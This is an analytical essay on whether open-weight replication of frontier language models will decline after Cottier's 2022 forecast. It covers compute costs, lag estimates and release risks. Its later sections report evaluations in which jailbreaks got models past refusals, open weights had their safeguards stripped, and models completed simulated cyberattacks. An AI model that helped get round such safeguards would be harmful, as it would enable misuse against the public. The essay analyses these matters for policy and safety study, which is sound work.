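# Will open replication of frontier language models fall off?

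## The 2022 forecast and what it claims

A handful of companies make the strongest language models and keep them closed, so customers can use a model over the internet but never receive a copy. Other developers have repeatedly built models of about the same strength months or years later and let anyone download them. In December 2022 Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, described the early history of this pattern in a series of posts called *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He forecast that the pattern would continue for at least five years, until at least December 2027. After that, he thought it would more likely than not decline substantially, either because the leading companies would be too far ahead to match or because the developers able to match them would consider their own models too dangerous to give away.

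### Weights, and matching a closed model without them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Engineers choose the function's structure, called its architecture, before training. Training then sets the numbers inside that structure, which are called weights or parameters. A program runs the model on a huge body of text in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, this was ten times as many as any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses every weight in every prediction.

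An open-weight model is a model whose trained weights anyone can download and run. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, train it further for new purposes and ignore any conditions its maker wanted to impose. OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers and offered an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text in and gets text back. In 2024, TIME made the same distinction between closed models, whose makers control the terms of access, and open models, which anyone can download and modify.

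That is a weaker condition than open source, though many writers, including Cottier, use the two terms interchangeably. Software is open source when anyone may read, change and rebuild it. Rebuilding a model requires the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of them, and developers rarely release either. Only one of the nine models in Cottier's case studies was released with its complete dataset, and the developers of five kept the training code private. The Open Source Initiative's 2026 article *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists open-weight AI and "Open Source AI" separately.

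Other developers can match a closed model without seeing its weights if they know how it was trained and can pay to repeat the process. Training again from new random numbers yields different weights with much the same abilities. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta, the parent company of Facebook, did this with GPT-3. Meta took the architecture and the hyperparameters (training settings, such as how much each step changes the weights) largely from OpenAI's own paper. The text came from existing public collections, including parts of the Pile, which the volunteer collective EleutherAI had assembled. The code used Megatron-LM, training software that the chip company NVIDIA had published. Meta still had to do the expensive part, the training itself, which took 992 of NVIDIA's A100 chips and about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during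 that time.

Developers do not have to follow the recipe so closely. Cottier counts nine models comparable to GPT-3 that preceded Meta's, and the developers of all nine changed the design in some way, usually to beat GPT-3 or to differ from it. He calls this incremental research. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, by collecting a closed model's answers through its API.

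Cottier defines replication narrowly. The new model must start from random weights, copy the original's architecture exactly, and score within two percentage points of it on the benchmarks (standard tests) used for both. This definition suited 2022, when laboratories still published their designs, but it cannot be applied when the architecture is secret. His forecast does not depend on it. The forecast concerns the spread of the leaders' capabilities, and it counts a developer as keeping up if it can match the best results within one year, with any design. Open replication in this wider sense means that another developer matches the capability of an earlier closed frontier model and publishes the weights.

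### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, built by the British laboratory DeepMind seven months after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind dates Gopher to December 2020 but described it only a year later, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and did not release the weights. Until then, hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew about it. "Frontier" ordinarily means the most capable models publicly available at a given time. The internal frontier, which includes unreleased models inside laboratories, can be well ahead of the public one, as it was in 2021.

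Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. That interval is a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Strictly, the lag was longer, because OPT-175B was not fully open-weight. Meta released smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters, publicly but gave the largest only on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. BLOOM, a similarly sized model from the BigScience research collaboration, followed later that year with weights that anyone could download, though BigScience had not set out to copy GPT-3. In November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

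Whether OPT-175B equalled GPT-3 is also open to doubt. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 16 standard language tasks and reported rough parity on ten, worse results on three, and erratic scores from both families of models on the rest. Cottier calculated an average shortfall of about 2%, which only just met his threshold. Readers then told him that people who used the model found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and he replied that if he were starting again he would probably not class it as a successful replication. On that later view, the forecast's founding case fails the strict definition and counts only in the looser sense that Meta came close and gave many outsiders a model to work with. It is also an early warning that a replication can match the original on benchmarks and still be worse in use.

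The costs are the most informative part of the case. Rethink Priorities gives the estimates below, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials and preliminary experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

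The follower paid about a seventh of the leader's price for the final run. Most of the difference came from better chips. The A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100, which OpenAI had used. Algorithms were also improving. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that a smaller model trained on more text performs better for the same compute, and Cottier estimated that applying this result could match GPT-3 with about a third of the original compute. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data.

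Even at the lower price, few developers could attempt a replication. Cottier concluded that limited access to compute had held other developers back most, followed by a shortage of people with experience of training large models. He estimated that compute in a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries (with an interval of 3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text. Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. With a total compute budget of $10 million, about four people with two years of collective experience could have built a GPT-3 equivalent by 2022, whereas with $2 million only the best three to seven laboratories could have done so. Groups without such sums needed a sponsor. French research agencies gave roughly €3 million for BLOOM's training, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent EleutherAI hardware free of charge for a model that had only 20 billion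 parameters.

Secrecy about methods seemed to matter less. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters would reduce the compute needed to replicate it by 8%, and guessed that OPT-175B would have arrived two weeks earlier if OpenAI's training code had been public. These are one analyst's guesses about models that now look small. Still, they suggest that compute mattered most, followed by skill, and that written knowledge mattered noticeably less than either, which explains why he expected cost to determine who could keep up.

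### The forecast itself

Cottier called the push for openness "reactive" because the publishers presented it as a response to other people's secrecy. Meta complained in its paper that restricted access kept researchers from studying how large models work and from reducing their bias and toxicity. BigScience announced BLOOM as a way to change the fact that only a few industrial labs could use the technology. The first half of the forecast is that this dynamic would "essentially continue" for at least five years.

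He gave no probability for that half as a whole, but he did for the two predictions behind it. He was 70% confident that at least one developer would stay within a year of the state of the art and would want to spread capabilities deliberately. He was 80% confident that poorer groups would remain frustrated by their lack of access and that their demands would prompt such a developer to act. If the two predictions are independent, the chance of both is 56%, which is less confidence than the word "expect" suggests. Cottier acknowledged that the open side had not yet met the one-year standard, since Meta had taken about two years. With about fourteen months left, the standard looks easy to meet. Epoch AI, the research institute that Cottier later joined, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single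 score for each model.

The second half of the forecast is that, after five years, this source of diffusion is more than 50% likely to be "substantially reduced", for one of two reasons. The leading developers may be so far ahead, and have such strong reasons not to publish, that nobody else can spread their capabilities through replication. Alternatively, even developers that keep up and have been deliberately releasing models may decide that the best models have become so powerful that publishing the weights is too risky.

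Cottier argues only briefly for this half. Companies have some selfish reasons to publish, such as reputation and the chance that outsiders will find and share improvements. But they also want to keep a lead in capabilities, protect commercial secrets, avoid attention from regulators, and prevent the harm and embarrassment that misuse would bring. He expected the reasons against publishing to outweigh the reasons for it as models grew more valuable. This argument is about the leading companies, and he says little about the developers behind them, whose behaviour decides the second route, except that more powerful models are more dangerous to release. He does not divide the probability between the two routes.

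The second half has no end date either. It could mean that releases will have shrunk soon after December 2027, or merely that they will shrink at some point after it. On the second reading, no run of open releases could prove it wrong, however long. The forecast gives no measure for "substantially", and Cottier described the five-year window as somewhat arbitrary. Rethink Priorities labels all the predictions in the series as low to medium confidence. When asked how much depended on GPT-3 as the single point of reference, Cottier said that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for the broader claims would move by 20 percentage points on average. A shift of that size could lower "more than 50%" to well below even odds.

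### The companion forecasts

Cottier also made two predictions about the leading developers. He was 70% confident that the top three, whoever they might be, would on average become more closed in what they publish. In 2022 he named Google, DeepMind and OpenAI as the top three. He was 65% confident that Google in particular would openly publish fewer of its best language models.

Both appear to have come true. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) describes frontier models as "universally proprietary or closed", which includes Google's. Google had published the weights of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but then withheld those of LaMDA and PaLM, its strongest models of 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason for such decisions. OpenAI has since released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but State of AI places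 it a tier below the frontier, so it hardly counts against the forecast.

For weights, though, the prediction about the top three was not bold, since by 2022 their best models were already unavailable for download. The larger change would be for them to publish less about their methods, which every developer in Cottier's case studies had described in some detail. There is less evidence of that change. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* quotes a claim that the leading laboratories "have stopped publishing their advances" and that open models would therefore fall further behind. The essay rejects that conclusion because the gap between open and closed models seemed to be closing. If the claim about secrecy is right, open developers kept up even without the leaders' published advances. In any case, a more closed top three encourages a reactive push for openness,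 so the success of these two predictions is not evidence that open replication is about to fall off.

### What "fall off" could mean

Old capabilities would keep spreading even if open replication declined. As Cottier pointed out in a reply to a reader, the cost of building a given system drops over time, so a model on the level of GPT-3 will only get easier to make. But the supply of open-weight models close to the current frontier can decline in several ways.

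The lag might lengthen, so that new open-weight models still appear but only match the closed models of two or three years earlier. The number of open publishers, meaning developers that release the weights of their strongest or near-strongest models, might shrink. Or nobody might release anything close to the best public models. Having fewer publishers matters least in itself, because a single release serves everyone who can download it, but it makes the supply depend on the decisions of one or two companies. A longer lag is easy to confuse with a wider gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. When closed models improve faster, the gap widens even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind.

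If the leading laboratories pull away, which is the first route, open-weight models should lag further behind the frontier while publishers keep releasing whatever they can build. Some publishers will drop out as the cost rises, and at the extreme nobody releases anything near the frontier because only the leading group has such models. If fear of misuse is the cause, which is the second route, developers stay capable but withhold their best weights. Publishers then become fewer, and publication at the frontier can end suddenly when the last company still doing it decides to stop. The lag lengthens on both routes, so distinguishing them requires looking at the models that former open publishers keep for paying customers. Those models fall behind the frontier if the leaders have pulled away, and stay close to it if caution is the reason.

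Open replication could also fall off in ways that belong to neither route. An open publisher might close its models because it has found customers and wants to charge them, without any worry about danger. A government might forbid the release of model weights. Either event would reduce the supply of open-weight models as surely as the causes Cottier named, but neither would confirm his forecast as literally stated.

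## The case that the leading labs will pull away

Cottier argued only briefly for the first route, in which open replication falls off because nobody can match the leaders. Other writers have since argued for it at length, citing four advantages of the leading labs: more compute, secret methods, unreleased models, and AI that speeds up the labs' own research.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of divergence

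In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the approach of superhuman AI, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner attributed the success of open models to published research. Until shortly before then, laboratories had published their best techniques, so any newcomer with enough money could reproduce their models, as Meta did with GPT-3. By 2024 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, and Aschenbrenner thought academic researchers were contributing little to progress at the frontier.

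He also expected existing training methods to stop working, because laboratories were running short of text to train on, a limit he called the data wall. To get past it they would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or training on text that other models had written. One laboratory might find such a method and advance quickly while its rivals made little progress. Open source, he wrote, "will have a much harder time competing". In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted "far more divergence ahead" between proprietary and open models within a couple of years. He put the advantage of a few American laboratories at the equivalent of 10 or 100 times as much compute, or more.

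Aschenbrenner forecast that the lead would last only if the labs' secrets did not leak, and he thought they would leak. Without much better security, he expected the labs to lose their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. This makes his forecast hard to judge, because if open models lag only slightly, the cause could be theft or a mistake in his reasoning.

The new method arrived a few months later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that it took 8.5 months for an open-weight model, an updated version of R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to match o1-preview on a set of benchmarks from that period. Open-weight models took about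 five or six months to match the next generation of closed models, which were built to carry out long tasks as agents. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) accordingly grades Aschenbrenner's prediction that open source would fade as his one clear miss. The scorecard also points out that DeepSeek had made real advances in model design, which is evidence that theft was not the whole explanation. The forecast failed on its stated timeline, but the argument behind it could still hold for a method that outsiders cannot work out or copy so quickly. The reasoning method used in o1 was hard to keep secret because, once o1 was on sale, every competitor knew that the method worked and could study the model's answers.

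### The warning from Beijing

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has made a version of this case, which is more surprising because Zhipu publishes the weights of its GLM models. In January 2026 he told a summit in Beijing that recent open releases had led some people to think China had overtaken the United States. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that "our gap might still be widening" because American models are mostly closed. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* instead gives his reason as the many models that the United States has not released. In that version, he was talking about the internal frontier, which outsiders cannot measure. He gave no figures for either version.

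His remark was about countries, but it bears on open replication because many of the leading publishers of open models are Chinese. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same summit that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said the Americans put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation, while his own team used most of its compute to meet existing commitments. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

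Cottier's forecast, however, depends on followers staying within a year of the leaders, which is much easier than surpassing them. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was far more confident about following. He said that Chinese teams can usually work out how to do something within months once somebody has proved it possible.

Tang sounded more hopeful by June. Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?* reports that he expected a Chinese model to match Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship, before the end of the year, which was sooner than Elon Musk expected. By August the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues had chosen, although SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for its daily work. Tang's January warning is best taken as an informed guess about hidden American progress.

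### Scenarios without open models

Some forecasters think the leading labs are so likely to pull away that they hardly mention open models in their accounts of the future. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a few leading labs and governments through the arrival of superintelligence. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* criticizes the scenario for using the term "open source" only once, in an aside about activists. Its sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), makes the same criticism of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

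The objection is that a dangerous capability is still dangerous a year later. By February 2028 in *AI 2027*, a closed model can produce plans for a synthetic organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029 and remove any safeguards the publisher had added. Yet the scenario runs to 2030 without mentioning this risk.

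Kokotajlo replied that a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, though he said he was not confident. By then the leaders would have an "army of superintelligences" able to find and stop terrorists, or to limit the damage from attacks it failed to prevent. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, "it is so long that it means irrelevance". The sequel answers that the risk is arriving before the protection. In February 2026 there was already evidence that models could help people develop biological weapons, and no superintelligences existed to stop them. It also doubts that any one country could monitor the users of open models worldwide, however good its technology.

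The two sides mostly disagree about whether open models will matter, which is a separate question from whether anyone will publish them. Kokotajlo thinks it's possible that open models will lag by about a year, and that this would leave them powerless. By Cottier's one-year standard, they could still count as keeping up. When Kokotajlo says the leaders would be "so far ahead", he could equally mean a huge difference in capability or a long delay.

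### Where the lead would come from

Compute is the most visible advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas as well as train larger models. Some innovations also save a larger share of compute at larger scale, which helps the richest labs most. The spending ratio could rise as American companies build data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

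Secrecy would let a lab keep its efficiency gains from competitors. Aschenbrenner thought such secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge for years even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation.

Withholding a model protects it from distillation, because competitors cannot collect its answers. It also hides part of the lab's lead. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and a lag measured from the release date leaves out that time.

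The most powerful of the four advantages would be AI that does AI research. A leading laboratory could set many copies of its best model to work on the next one, which would in turn be better at research. Epoch AI describes the benefit in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. The leader could then pull away even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

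### How large a lead it takes

A simple formula shows how much each advantage adds to the lag. Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by a factor *G* every year. The strongest open publisher has 1/*k* of the leader's compute. Copying raises its efficiency, so that it gets *m* times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does. Its effective compute is therefore *m*/*k* of the leader's. The lag is the time since the leader was at that level, during which the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*/*m*. Taking logarithms gives:

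lag in years = ln(*k*/*m*) / ln(*G*)

This illustration uses *G* = 15, slightly below the 18 a year implied by Aschenbrenner's best guess of a rise of about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. Epoch AI's spending comparison suggests *k* = 10. The value *m* = 3 is a round figure in line with Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage "several times". If *m* is below 1, the leader has efficient methods that the follower lacks, and copying does not make up for them.

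| Case (*G* = 15) | *k* | *m* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 5 months |
| Copying gives no advantage | 10 | 1 | 10 months |
| The leader's compute advantage triples | 30 | 3 | 10 months |
| Secret methods worth 10 times the compute | 10 | 0.1 | 20 months |
| Secret methods worth 100 times the compute | 10 | 0.01 | 31 months |

The first result is close to the four months that Epoch AI has measured, but the inputs are too rough for the agreement to prove much. The calculation is more useful for showing that the lag depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. The leader can spend far more every year without pulling away if the follower's spending grows by the same factor. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag of recent years to a constant compute ratio.

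Each doubling of *k*/*m* adds only about three months. A lag of two years needs a *k*/*m* of 225, nearly 70 times the starting value. Secrecy could in principle supply most of that increase, but the labs would have to keep their secrets for years. On Aschenbrenner's baseline trend, better algorithms improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year. A tenfold advantage from secrecy would therefore require about two years of progress that no follower has learned or rediscovered, and a hundredfold advantage would require about four. He counted some gains from training and tools separately, so the actual times might be shorter.

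For the lag to keep growing, the leader must improve faster than the follower. Suppose the follower starts five months behind, and AI researchers then double the leader's annual growth factor to 30 while the follower's stays at 15. The lag stays at five months for the first five months, while the follower matches progress the leader made at the old rate, and then grows by about 2.4 months each year. The follower would be a year behind after about three years. The gap in capability widens immediately, so measuring it would give earlier warning.

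If the leader accelerated faster, packing two years of the old progress into each year, *G* would be 225 and the lag would eventually grow by six months a year. A year-old model would have 1/225 of the leader's effective compute, compared with 1/15 before. Kokotajlo's position requires acceleration of about this size or larger. The lag would also grow if chip controls slowed the follower. Cutting its growth factor from 15 to 7.5 while the leader's stayed at 15 would add about three months a year from the start.

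### Where the formula may fail

The formula assumes smooth progress. Cloutier and colleagues instead describe cycles in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then reverse-engineer it. During such a cycle, the lag depends mainly on how long the copying takes. A discovery worth ten times the compute would add ten months at *G* = 15, but only if competitors took at least that long to copy it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also observes that the gap "resets every release cycle". The leaders would pull away if they made discoveries faster than followers could copy them, even with the compute ratio unchanged.

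The formula also leaves out the time it takes to copy a model. When *m* equals *k*, the formula gives a lag of zero, which would mean the follower could match a model on the day it appeared. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need to train a model with it, which might take three months.

Diminishing returns to compute, often thought to favour open models, narrow the performance gap between the best closed and open models because the leader's extra spending buys a smaller improvement. But they need not shorten the lag, because the follower faces the same diminishing returns. If rising costs slowed both equally, so that *G* fell from 15 to 4, the lag in the starting case would grow from five months to ten. The lag shortens only if the leader runs into a limit on money, chips or electricity before the follower does, which lowers *k*.

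The value of *k* also depends on who decides to publish. If a company with as much compute as the leaders released its best weights, *k* would immediately drop to about 1. If the best-funded open publisher closed its models, *k* would jump to the value for the next-best-funded one. The first route assumes that open publishers will always have fewer resources than the leaders. Most do in 2026, but that reflects company strategy as much as technology.

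Finally, *m* may change with the lag. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so copying might help it more and keep it from falling behind as quickly. Withholding models weakens this effect because followers can't copy the models that would help them most. The leaders' best chance of pulling away is therefore to use their strongest models for research without releasing them to customers, which raises *G* for themselves and lowers *m* for everyone else. But they would lose the income from selling those models, which helps pay for the compute behind *k*.

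## The case that publishers will judge their models too dangerous

A company that keeps up with the leaders may still stop publishing because it considers its best model too dangerous to release openly. Cottier barely argued for this second route in 2022. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), on which Cottier gave comments, was the first to make the argument in full. It concluded that open publication had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to appear in the near future could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

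### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that serves its model through an API can watch for dangerous requests, ban the people who send them, and repair or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in July 2026 that monitoring and bans depend on controlling access, so a developer cannot apply them to every user once the weights are public. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that by September 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face already carried thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

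In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Because it controls access to Claude, it could ban the accounts, and it also reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this kind of oversight is much harder with open-weight models because people can run them on their own hardware. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably never hear of such use, and could not stop it if it did.

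A publisher that discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model can issue a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues note that it cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have reason to keep the old one. Testing before release cannot rule out danger either, because users can train the model further and give it abilities it lacked when the publisher tested it. The publisher therefore has to be confident that any version users could make from the model would also be safe.

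Ordinary software can't be recalled once its code is published either, but publishing code has generally helped defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Attackers can study the published weights for as long as they like. Finding a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, fixing them is often not straightforward, and the fixes may never reach products that others have built on the model.

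Dario Amodei made a narrower version of this argument in July 2026. He accepted that open models also help defenders, but saw a severe imbalance in biology, where a capable model might help an attacker quickly while defences would take years to build. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. Anthropic keeps its own models closed, so Amodei could affect the second route only by persuading the companies that publish theirs.

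A calculation with invented numbers shows why permanence should matter even to a publisher that expects a release to do more good than harm. Suppose a model will be useful for 36 months and publishing it brings one unit of benefit a month, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and also causes 15 units of harm a month. Publishing today is then worth 36 − (0.05 × 15 × 36) = 9 units on average. The publisher could instead keep the model under close supervision for six months and publish it only if it proves safe. That is worth 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 units on average, about three times as much. This result depends on six months being enough to reveal the danger, and on nobody else publishing an equally capable model in the meantime.

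Permanence also benefits users. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes both AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" and its list of benefits, one of which is that no provider can change or shut down a model its users rely on. A publisher cannot limit that benefit to honest users.

On this argument, publishers would withhold only models above some level of capability, and perhaps only temporarily. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They recommended withholding the most capable models "at least initially", and expected some to become safe to publish as society grew more resilient. Until then, they suggested that developers release models in stages or give vetted researchers special access. If publishers took this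 advice, open-weight models would keep appearing, but after a longer delay.

### What testers have found

A careful publisher would want to know how readily its model helps people who mean harm, and how useful that help is to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested both. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

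Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both when asked directly and when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop an attack on a known software flaw, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

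These results are a lower bound on how much the model would help a determined user, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place and such a user would remove them first. A publisher should therefore give more weight to what the model can do without safeguards than to its refusal rate.

On that measure the evidence from mid-2026 is fairly reassuring. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on ExploitBench. This benchmark scores how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. K3 never reached the most severe level, full control of the target, while the American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American companies' system-level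 safeguards, so these results show what the models are able to do, not what ordinary customers can get from them.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August after a two-week delay for safety testing, is more worrying. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once without refusing any task. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar assessment. Anthropic's own tests showed a much smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14%.

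Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because it fears misuse. If Anthropic's figures are a fair guide, Z.ai published a model with nearly the same ability in this respect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and a single success rate is weak evidence of how serious the attacks were. Still, the two companies drew very different conclusions about models that scored within two percentage points of each other, so it is hard to say what level of capability would persuade all developers to stop publishing their models.

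Publishers may also think that the worst danger lies elsewhere. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent threat is closed laboratories using AI to build ever more powerful AI. danielms adds that current open-weight models are too weak to improve themselves this way, and that the people who download them lack the compute. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument addresses loss of control over AI, but not the fear of hacking and biological weapons.

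### The cryptography disclosures

In late 2026 AI companies announced discoveries about encryption that show what a developer gives up by publishing. On 30 November Anthropic described a new attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods that cryptographers had thought even quantum computers could not break. The attack is purely theoretical: three independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. A fairly simple change would also protect closely related methods. But one of the reviewers called the result a surprise, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried that it pointed to a weakness later technology could exploit.

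Two days later, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, said that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not say which systems. According to The Paypers, the agencies judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, but expected cybercriminals and American adversaries to have the same capabilities eventually. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not yet reveal the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

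Anthropic made its discovery with unreleased models, and it could show drafts to cryptographers and the government before announcing anything. If the weights had been public, anyone with enough skill and computing power could have looked for the same weakness, and the company could not have chosen when the news came out. This is the strongest recent example of the value of holding a model back, though the practical stakes are unknown because the agencies have kept the details secret. They responded by urging organizations to upgrade their encryption before the capabilities spread, so they do not seem to expect anyone to hold such models back for long.

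Chinese AI models are already helping to find flaws in proposed encryption standards. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China examined 119 proposals for new Chinese standards. In two months they recorded 556 flaws and credited Chinese models with finding 63 of them, including 25 critical ones. A model from Z.ai found 56 of the 63, according to Boursorama's *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement*, a translated Reuters report.

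These proposals are experimental, and the public review is meant to find their flaws early, so Z.ai could reasonably cite the work as a benefit of its models. It could also see the work as a warning, because the same skill might turn up a flaw in a system that people already depend on. The figures show that the skill is no longer confined to American laboratories, but not which of these outcomes a publisher should expect.

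### What one more release adds

Defenders of open publication answer that publishers should judge a release by its marginal risk rather than by how dangerous the model is overall. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. It found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison. If a wrongdoer could get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights deprives honest users of the model without protecting anyone.

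The best direct test in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within the range of chance. AI made success on a typical single task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI being a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

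A publisher could fairly have cited this result in favour of releasing a model from mid-2025, but it is much weaker support for a release today. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after the trial ended, and nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial also could only have detected a very large improvement, because so few people in either group finished the sequence.

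OpenAI applied the marginal test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and, as Özcan and colleagues recount, concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard keeps shifting. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one even though no single publisher adds much. If each release raised the risk by 20% and publishers considered that acceptable, ten releases would multiply the original risk by about six.

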